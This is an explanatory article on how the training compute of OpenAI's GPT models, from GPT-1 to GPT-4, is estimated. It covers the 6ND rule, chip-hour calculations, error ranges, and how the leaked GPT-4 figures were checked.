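# Training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-6, and why a new number came to mean a hundredfold increase

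## What training compute is and how outsiders estimate it

GPT is the American company OpenAI's series of language models, which are programs that read and write text. The series began in 2018, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce such a model. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew roughly 100 times with each new whole number, and people began to define a generation by that ratio, with a half number meaning about a tenfold increase. It is hard to establish whether later models kept to the pattern, because OpenAI disclosed enough to work out the compute of its early models but much less about the ones since. Most of the ratios therefore rest on estimates by outsiders.

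Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Writers often use "FLOPs" for both, so readers have to tell from context which one is meant. A large model of 2024 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is a 4 followed by 25 zeros. People compare totals this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude.

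A model consists mainly of parameters, adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. The text it learns from is split into tokens, chunks of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first stage and traditionally the largest, the model predicts the next token throughout a vast body of text, and training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In recent models it includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

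### The final run and the work before it

In comparisons between GPT models, training compute covers only the final run that produced the released model, including post-training. Before that run, a company also uses a great deal of compute to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training text and train models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

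Those are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more of the time than a carefully tuned final run does. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI pieced together the $5 billion total from press reports of investor documents and had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research bill over two years. But the gap is wide enough that it would remain after a fair amount of correction. A company can train a model with 100 times the compute of its last one while its total compute grows by a quite different factor.

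Even what counts as part of the final run depends on the definition used. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that carry extra duties, and the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains what companies should count. Companies may leave out exploratory research and safety testing. They should include the compute used to make any private synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100. Outsiders can rarely see how much compute a company used for any of these activities.

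### Counting from the model

The simplest estimate needs two numbers, the parameters and the tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the rule that nearly everyone now uses:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated text each time it is used. The 6 is there because training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token.

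1. In the forward pass, the model reads the token and makes its prediction. The chip multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That is 2 FLOP.
2. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to improve the prediction. It has to find how the error depends on the parameter itself, and also how it depends on the number that came in, so that it can pass the correction back to earlier layers. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass, which makes 4 FLOP.

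Six FLOP per parameter per token, then, times all the parameters and all the tokens. (Kaplan and colleagues gave their totals in petaflop-days, a unit that also turns up in other early OpenAI papers. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)

The rule is an approximation that omits part of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted part grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because it is small when the model's width, meaning how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, is large compared with a twelfth of the text length. Most large models meet that condition easily.

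Misreading N can cause a bigger error. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides their parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N has to mean active parameters, because the rest do no arithmetic for that token. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's handbook for its public database of AI models, therefore tells staff to count only the active experts. The rule also assumes that each token uses each active parameter once, which is false for looped architectures that run it through the same layers several times.

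### Counting from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware and needs nothing about the model's design:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips the company used, how long it used them, the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. The peak speed should be the figure for the number format used in the run, because chips work faster at lower precision. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

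Some of these inputs are usually guesses. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that training iGPT-L, an image-generating model, took roughly 2,500 days of work on one V100 chip, but did not state the number format or utilisation. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit format common at the time, with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 45% utilisation, the estimate would have been 50% higher.

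For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from the model itself when it can. For closed models, estimators often have to use whatever information the company has revealed.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to try both methods on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes it as a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. The model has 405 billion parameters, and the team pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the team's own figure.

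The second method multiplies the chips' speed by their running time. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) that were then the standard chips for AI training. Each did useful work at 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s depending on the stage of training, a utilisation of 38–43%. Meta's fact sheet on the model lists 30.84 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 78 days on all 16,384 chips. At 400 trillion FLOP/s, that gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17% more than the first method's estimate. The full range of reported speeds gives 4.2 to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

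Lost time could explain some of the excess. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the run spent a little over 90% of the elapsed time on useful training and lost the rest to faults and restarts. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, the chip-based estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The remaining gap may come from attention arithmetic, which the factor of 6 leaves out. Including it would raise the model-based estimate by about 4% at the text length used for most of the run, and by more in a final stage on long documents. The GPU-hours may also cover post-training. Either way, the two methods agree to within the 30% error that the European Commission allows companies in their own estimates. Epoch AI found similar agreement for an older Meta model, Llama 2 70B, with estimates of 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the chips and 8.4 × 10²³ from the model.

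It is still easy to get the Llama estimate wrong. The team described 54 days of the run in detail to show how often hardware failed, and a reader could mistake those days for the whole run. Meta's fact sheet gives a total of 39.3 million GPU-hours, but that total covers three models. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak in the relevant format as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk. The asterisk means that the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros, and the peak is half as high without it, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page. The Llama run reached about 41% of the lower figure.

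| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Working | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| From the chips | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 s × 400 trillion FLOP/s | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| From the chips, less a tenth for lost time | as above × 0.9 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistake: 54 days as the whole run | 16,384 chips × 54 days × 400 trillion FLOP/s | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistake: hours for all three models | 39.3 million hours × 3,600 s × 400 trillion FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
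| Mistake: peak speed with sparsity | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 s × 1,979 trillion FLOP/s × 41% | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |

When a company publishes neither the size of a model nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. Its researchers fit a curve of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches the new model's scores. When they tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than 4 for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2. They do not use the method for models that reason at length before answering, because the link between score and training compute may be different for those models. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute improves scores, because they are based on that assumption.

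### More parameters, more compute?

Companies used to advertise parameter counts, and people still quote them as a measure of scale. They are a poor measure of training compute because they leave out the number of tokens a model is trained on. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B and was trained on nearly nine times as many tokens, so its training compute was almost 50 times larger. If a developer raises both parameters and tokens tenfold, compute goes up a hundredfold.

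Parameter count and training compute can even move in opposite directions. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued from prices and response speeds that the leading models of late 2024 were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4. Once millions of people were using these models, running costs mattered more, so it made economic sense to train a smaller model on more text. Meta's Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B but took about eight times as much compute to train.

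### How errors carry over into a ratio

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so errors in the inputs multiply too. If the chip count and the utilisation are each 1.5 times too high, the compute estimate is 2.25 times too high. It is therefore natural to state the uncertainty as a factor ("within a factor of 2") rather than as plus or minus some amount.

The ratio between two models' compute can be more uncertain than either estimate. Suppose each estimate may be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the newer model appears to have taken 100 times the compute of the older one. If the newer model's estimate is twice its true value and the older model's is half its true value, the true ratio is 25. If the errors are reversed, the true ratio is 400.

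Those extremes are unlikely, because independent errors seldom both reach their limits in opposite directions. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is about 2.7 rather than 4, which gives a range of roughly 38 to 270. An error that affects both estimates by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. For example, someone who assumes 40% utilisation for both runs when both achieved 30% still gets the right ratio, although both totals are wrong. This helps less when one estimate comes from a published token count and the other from a leak about hardware, as tends to happen when an old model is compared with a new one.

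Epoch AI gives each record in its database a grade, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

- **Confident** means within a factor of 3. The developer reported the figures, or the only thing missing is something like utilisation, which does not vary much.
- **Likely** means within a factor of 10. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical model that trained for a week on one V100. Its authors did not state the number format, which alone could change the answer fourfold.
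- **Speculative** means within a factor of about 30. These estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for things that nobody reported, or on secondhand accounts. GPT-4 is Epoch AI's own example.

The grade reflects the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and amount of data), so the compute figure can be more reliable than its label, though compute is usually the least certain of the three. The bands are also generous. Llama's two estimates, for example, differ by far less than a factor of 3. If the bands are taken at face value, though, under the same bell-curve assumption, an apparent hundredfold increase between two Confident models could be anything from about 20-fold to 470-fold. Between a Confident model and a Speculative one, the range is about 3-fold to 3,700-fold.

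## From GPT-1 to GPT-3, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI published enough about GPT-1 and GPT-3 for outsiders to work out the training compute of both without much guesswork. For GPT-2, it left out how many times the model went through its training text, so the starting point of the first famous hundredfold increase, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, is poorly known.

### GPT-1

The first GPT came out in June 2018. It had 117 million parameters and learned from a few thousand books, about 5 GB of text. OpenAI published its training compute along with the working:

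8 GPUs × 30 days × 12 trillion FLOP/s × 33% utilisation = 0.96 petaflop-days

That is 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under the 6ND rule, a model with 117 million parameters uses that much compute when training on about 118 billion tokens. Five gigabytes of English is only a little over 1 billion tokens, so GPT-1 probably trained on its books about 100 times.

OpenAI listed the month of training on eight GPUs as a drawback of its method, because many earlier language projects had needed only one. But it also said that more compute and data could improve the model considerably, since it had trained the model on one ordinary machine with a small collection of books.

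### GPT-2 and the missing number

GPT-2 followed in February 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described four models in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The smallest was the same size as GPT-1, and they called the largest, with 1.54 billion parameters, GPT-2. They trained all four on WebText, about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It came to 40 GB of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens at about four characters each.

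"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" also gives the batch size, the amount of text the model reads between adjustments of its parameters, as 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. It does not state how many adjustments were made or how often the model went through WebText, and it does not describe the chips, so both methods of estimating compute require a guess. Its only remark on the length of training is that all four models would still have improved with more.

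The 6ND rule gives about 9.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training GPT-2 on one pass through WebText, barely more than GPT-1's entire training run. Each further pass would add the same amount, so any estimate of GPT-2's total compute depends on a guess at the number of passes.

GPT-2's training compute can be guessed from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which shares four authors with the GPT-2 paper. They trained their models on an enlarged WebText. A standard run updated the model 250,000 times with the same batch size as GPT-2, for a total of 131 billion tokens. If GPT-2 was trained the same way, its training made about 13 passes through WebText and took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

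Thomas (2026) makes a much higher guess in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*. Thomas, a programmer, had trained small GPT-2-style models that predicted text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but were worse at following instructions after further training, and suspected that OpenAI had trained for longer. Using data from someone else's report, Thomas calculated that OpenAI had made about 42 passes over its training data, but warned that the numbers were shaky. For the full-size GPT-2, that would mean 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Thomas then doubled the training of the small models to see whether this closed the gap. They got better at predicting text, but any gain in following instructions was too small to distinguish from noise, so the experiment did not settle how long OpenAI had trained.

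Epoch AI, in a study of how far training runs could grow by 2030, estimated that GPT-2 took around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, which corresponds to about 22 passes through the training data. This figure is close to the midpoint of the other two estimates on a logarithmic scale, so it is a reasonable central estimate, with a margin of about a factor of 2 either way. The lower half of that range may be a little more likely, because the recipe of Kaplan and colleagues came from the same laboratory as GPT-2. But the GPT-2 team tuned the training of each model by hand, and there is no evidence that it kept to the recipe's 250,000 adjustments.

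By all of these estimates, GPT-2 took well under 100 times as much training compute as GPT-1. An estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 gives a ratio of about 24, and the range of estimates from 1 to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP gives ratios between 12 and 48.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best documented of the early models. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported in May 2020 that it had 175 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives:

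6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ in its appendix on training compute, which differs only by rounding. Counting the attention arithmetic that the rule leaves out would add little more than 1% for GPT-3 and about 5% for GPT-2, which is small compared with the uncertainty over how many passes GPT-2 made through its training data.

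OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens drawn unevenly from a collection of about 500 billion, repeating the sources it thought were best. The training data included Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the largest source, a filtered copy of the web archive Common Crawl. If OpenAI had published only the size of the collection, as it did for GPT-2, an outsider who assumed one full pass would have overestimated the compute by two thirds.

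OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Brown and colleagues did not report how many chips they used or for how long, so the chip method cannot provide a second check. At 30% utilisation, a single V100 would have needed about 265 years to train the model.

GPT-3's training run was huge for a language model, but other kinds of AI had already come close to that scale or passed it. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which the British company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, in 2017. OpenAI had used 6.7 × 10²² FLOP on OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-3 took less than five times as much. OpenAI had therefore already worked at nearly the scale GPT-3 needed, which is part of why the step from GPT-2 took only 15 months.

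### The ratio between GPT-2 and GPT-3

With GPT-3's total so well established, nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from GPT-2. Under the 6ND rule, the ratio of compute is the ratio of parameters multiplied by the ratio of tokens:

compute ratio = 113 × (300 billion ÷ tokens GPT-2 read)

| Assumption about GPT-2 | Passes through WebText | Tokens read | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 ÷ GPT-2 |
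|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single pass | 1 | 10 billion | 9.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3,400 |
| Standard run of Kaplan and colleagues | 13 | 131 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 260 |
| Epoch AI's figure | 22 | 216 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 157 |
| Same number of tokens as GPT-3 | 30 | 300 billion | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 113 |
| Thomas's guess | 42 | 420 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 81 |

GPT-2 is very unlikely to have made only a single pass over its training text. GPT-1 appears to have made about 100, and developers at the time routinely repeated their text because large, clean collections were scarce. If the single-pass case is excluded, GPT-2 used between 1 and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 used about 80 to 300 times as much. A hundredfold increase is towards the lower end of that range. Epoch AI's figure implies an increase of about 160-fold.

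### A hundred times what?

When people first called GPT-3 a hundred times bigger than GPT-2, they were counting parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described GPT-2 as "over 100 times smaller, at 1.5 billion parameters", and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. Brown and colleagues used the same measure when they wrote that they had increased the model's capacity by over two orders of magnitude. Elsewhere in the same paper, "two more orders of magnitude" refers to compute, compared with the largest runs in earlier scaling research. The similar wording may explain why readers came to confuse the two measures.

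For this pair of models the confusion did little harm. The parameter ratio and the compute ratio are the same when both models read the same number of tokens, and GPT-2 probably read somewhere between a third of GPT-3's total and a little more than all of it. That was luck. The smaller GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters was nearly eight times the size of RoBERTa-Large, a language model from Facebook and the University of Washington, and yet Brown and colleagues put both at roughly 50 petaflop-days, because RoBERTa-Large had read far more text for its size. (Epoch AI's figure for RoBERTa-Large is about twice as high, so a factor of 2 either way is nothing unusual for models of this period.)

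Comparing the sizes of the training collections gives an even more misleading estimate of the increase in compute. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on an expert workshop, compared GPT-3's 570 GB of text with GPT-2's 40 GB. Both numbers are right, but multiplying that 14-fold difference by the 117-fold difference in parameters gives a compute ratio of more than 1,600. This calculation wrongly assumes that both models went through their text the same number of times.

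### Why OpenAI took so large a step

Kaplan and colleagues had published the main argument for a big jump four months before GPT-3. They trained models of many sizes, up to about that of GPT-2, and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. As they increased compute, the loss fell along a remarkably regular curve. If the developer chooses the model size well for the compute available, then:

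loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97, a reduction of about 3%. A tenfold increase lowers it by about 11% and a hundredfold increase by about 21%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

Because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, a fall of 21% is a larger improvement than it sounds. On the fitted curve, a well-designed model with GPT-2's compute has a loss of about 2.3, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. With GPT-3's compute, the loss is about 1.8, equivalent to choosing among six.

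The curve also suggests why OpenAI would have learned little from a small increase in compute. In early 2020 some researchers were arguing that scaling had reached its limit. Their evidence came from LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Doubling the model size between two recent systems had raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points. But if doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3%, small gains from small increases are expected. A hundredfold increase was large enough to show clearly whether the trend held.

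Most of the extra compute went into a larger model, which also followed from the scaling research. Kaplan and colleagues found that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. By their formula, the compute GPT-2 probably used would have suited a far larger model, with around 13 billion parameters. That helps explain how OpenAI could raise the number of parameters 113-fold while the number of tokens may not even have doubled. As Thomas explains, research in 2022 favoured much more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

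Training GPT-3 was still a gamble. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the curve held, and they had calculated that it must break down at some point, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly to support the predicted gains. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 took 3,640, which was within that range. Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the curve after extending it by two orders of magnitude.

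A lower loss did not guarantee a more useful model. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth progress in prediction might hide sudden changes in what models could do, but they had not tested this. Brown and colleagues wanted a model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. GPT-2 had shown signs of this ability, but its results were mostly poor.

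### What GPT-3 could do that GPT-2 could not

GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a handful of examples. It could add three-digit numbers, unscramble words and use a made-up word correctly after reading its definition once. It also wrote short news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones. On tests that OpenAI had given to both models, the scores rose a great deal:

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
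|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| CoQA (questions about a text, F1 score out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, answered from memory) | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

The test conditions differed. GPT-2 got its LAMBADA score with a filter that ruled out unlikely final words, and without it the model got 52.7%. On Natural Questions, GPT-2 had example questions and answers in its prompt, so the fairer comparison is with GPT-3's 29.9%. Radford and colleagues noted that Alec Radford tried 100 of these questions and got 14 right, or 17 counting three that he "should have gotten". They put human performance on CoQA at 89.

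Another test allows a rough check on the power law. Both teams measured how well their model predicted the Penn Treebank, an old collection of mostly newspaper text. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, and it fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. That is a 16% fall in loss, somewhat less than the 21% the law predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Part of the shortfall is expected, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's loss is higher by a roughly constant amount on text unlike its training data, which makes the same improvement a smaller percentage of the total.

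GPT-3 was still weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and did poorly on some reading tests. Compute also does not explain all of the gains. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, but its training text was larger and more varied. A bug also let some test material into that text, including a significant minority of LAMBADA, although Brown and colleagues found that this barely affected the LAMBADA score.

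The GPT-3 family itself provides better evidence for the effect of scale. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, so the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. On the LAMBADA benchmark, putting worked examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised the largest model's by 10.

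## GPT-4 and the second hundredfold step, 2020 to 2023

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. The usual estimate of its training compute is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 67 times GPT-3's total. That figure comes from a July 2023 leak, not an OpenAI publication, and most other estimates are based on the same leak.

### What OpenAI disclosed

GPT-4 is a Transformer, like its predecessors, and can read images as well as text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI pretrained it on public and licensed data, then trained it further using people's ratings of its answers. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. Three years earlier, Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's parameter count, number of training tokens and total training FLOP.

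OpenAI disclosed how well it had forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but it gave those models' compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's undisclosed total.

### Predicting the loss from small runs

Developers can tune a small model by training it many times with different settings. A run as large as GPT-4's costs too much for that, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behaved predictably at every scale. To test whether it had them, it trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted a curve through their final losses:

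L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The power law of Kaplan and colleagues has no such constant.

The floor makes a large difference over a long extrapolation. In an invented example, three small runs use a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the full compute, and end with losses of 5, 3 and 2. A curve with a floor of 1 fits all three, since the loss above the floor halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, from 4 to 2 to 1. It predicts a loss of 1.25 for the full run. A plain power law through the last two points predicts 0.89, which is below the floor.

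OpenAI measured compute on a scale where GPT-4's total equals 1, so the predicted loss was a + c. Each run used to make the prediction took at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If the usual estimate is right, the largest took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-2's training. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at partial results, and checked it on internal code that was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

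It also tried to predict the share of Python problems that GPT-4 would solve on a test called HumanEval. This took larger runs, of up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

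OpenAI had a better curve for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, and it could notice early if the run was going wrong.

### The leaked figures

In July 2023, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published a detailed account of GPT-4, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). They wrote that they had gathered the details from many sources, and argued that OpenAI was keeping the design secret because competitors could copy it. Only paying subscribers could read most of the account, but the details soon spread on Twitter and Pastebin (The Decoder, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*, 2023).

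According to the leak, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters. It has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and sends every token through two of them. Another 55 billion parameters handle attention and are active for every token. That makes 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion active parameters, rounded to 280 billion in the leak.

The leaked number of training tokens is 13 trillion. KDnuggets' *GPT-4 Details Have Been Leaked!* (2023) explains that this includes repeats, because the model went through its text twice and its code four times. The figure can therefore go straight into the 6ND rule:

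6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The leak also described the hardware. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online repost, lists about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. The A100 was NVIDIA's main AI chip before the H100, and its peak speed in the usual 16-bit format is 312 trillion FLOP/s. The middle of each range gives:

25,000 × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 34% × 95 days = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

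| Calculation for GPT-4 | Working | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model | 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 69 |
| From the chips, middle values | 25,000 chips, 95 days, 34% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 69 |
| From the chips, low end | 25,000 chips, 90 days, 32% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 62 |
| From the chips, high end | 25,000 chips, 100 days, 36% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 77 |
| Mistake: all parameters instead of active ones | 6 × 1.8 trillion × 13 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 450 |

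The total in the leak is 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated 2.1 × 10²⁵ from the reported hardware and training time, and the ratio of 67 uses Epoch's figure.

### Do the two methods really agree?

The two results match to within 1%, far more closely than the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta documented in detail. The match is probably too close for the results to be independent. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The total from the 6ND rule is 36% of that, or 32% of what the chips could perform in 100 days. These are exactly the two ends of the leaked utilisation range, so somebody may well have calculated the utilisation from the token count rather than measured it. In that case, the chip method simply reproduces the 6ND total.

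A later article from the same firm supports the same conclusion. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, kept the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 90 to 100 days but reduced the number of chips to about 20,000. Those chips would have needed a utilisation of 40–44% to reach that total. At the original 34%, they would have performed only 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 55 times GPT-3's compute.

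The leaked cost does not quite fit either. KDnuggets gives it as $63 million at $1 per chip-hour, which would pay for 25,000 chips for 105 days.

The hardware figures provide a rough check even without the leaked utilisation. At the 30–50% utilisation typical of large runs, 25,000 A100s would perform between 1.9 and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. The token-based estimate is near the bottom of that range. The leaked figures are therefore plausible, though a well-informed guess would also pass this check.

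There is a little other evidence. In June 2023, before the SemiAnalysis article, the programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. According to The Decoder, Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same. But both accounts may have come from the same people, and the total number of parameters does not determine how much compute it takes to train a mixture-of-experts model.

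The American company Inflection reported that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that this model took at least 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the reported total for its weaker predecessor. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to the leaked total, but Inflection may have relied on the leak too.

Taken literally, Epoch AI's Speculative grade for GPT-4 allows for anything from twice GPT-3's compute to about 2,000 times. The true range is surely much narrower, because the leaked details fit together well and OpenAI could plausibly have had only so many chips. An error of more than a factor of 2 would be surprising. No better figures seem to have replaced the leaked ones, since *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still used 90 to 100 days for GPT-4's training time.

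### Sixty-seven or a hundred?

OpenAI "wanted to scale 100x" from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Patel and Wong. If so, it probably fell about a third short. A hundredfold increase would have required 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To do that in 95 days, 25,000 A100s would have had to run at 49% utilisation, which was possible but unlikely. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, published two months before GPT-4, put the upper limit for A100s at around 60%, and restarts after hardware failures would have kept utilisation well below that in a run of this size.

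The total also depends on which training is counted. According to the leak, OpenAI trained the model on another 2 trillion tokens to teach it to handle images. If all of these tokens passed through the 280 billion active parameters, they would add 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and raise the ratio to about 80. They belong in the total only if they went into the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, which at first accepted only text from the public.

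### More text instead of a much larger model

The growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had a very different make-up from the growth before it.

| Increase | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (leaked figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 113-fold | 10-fold |
| Active parameters | 113-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Tokens read | about 1.4-fold | 43-fold |
| Training compute | about 160-fold | about 69-fold |

Most of the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from training on more text rather than from making the model larger. Since GPT-3, researchers had learned that they had been training large models on far too little text.

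In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models and analysed the results in three ways. For one analysis, they chose nine amounts of compute and trained models of many sizes with each, giving the smaller models more text so that the total compute stayed the same. The smallest models did badly because they lacked capacity, and the largest because they were trained on too little text. The best size was in between, and the researchers measured how it changed as compute increased.

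Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. With a hundred times more compute, a developer should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text.

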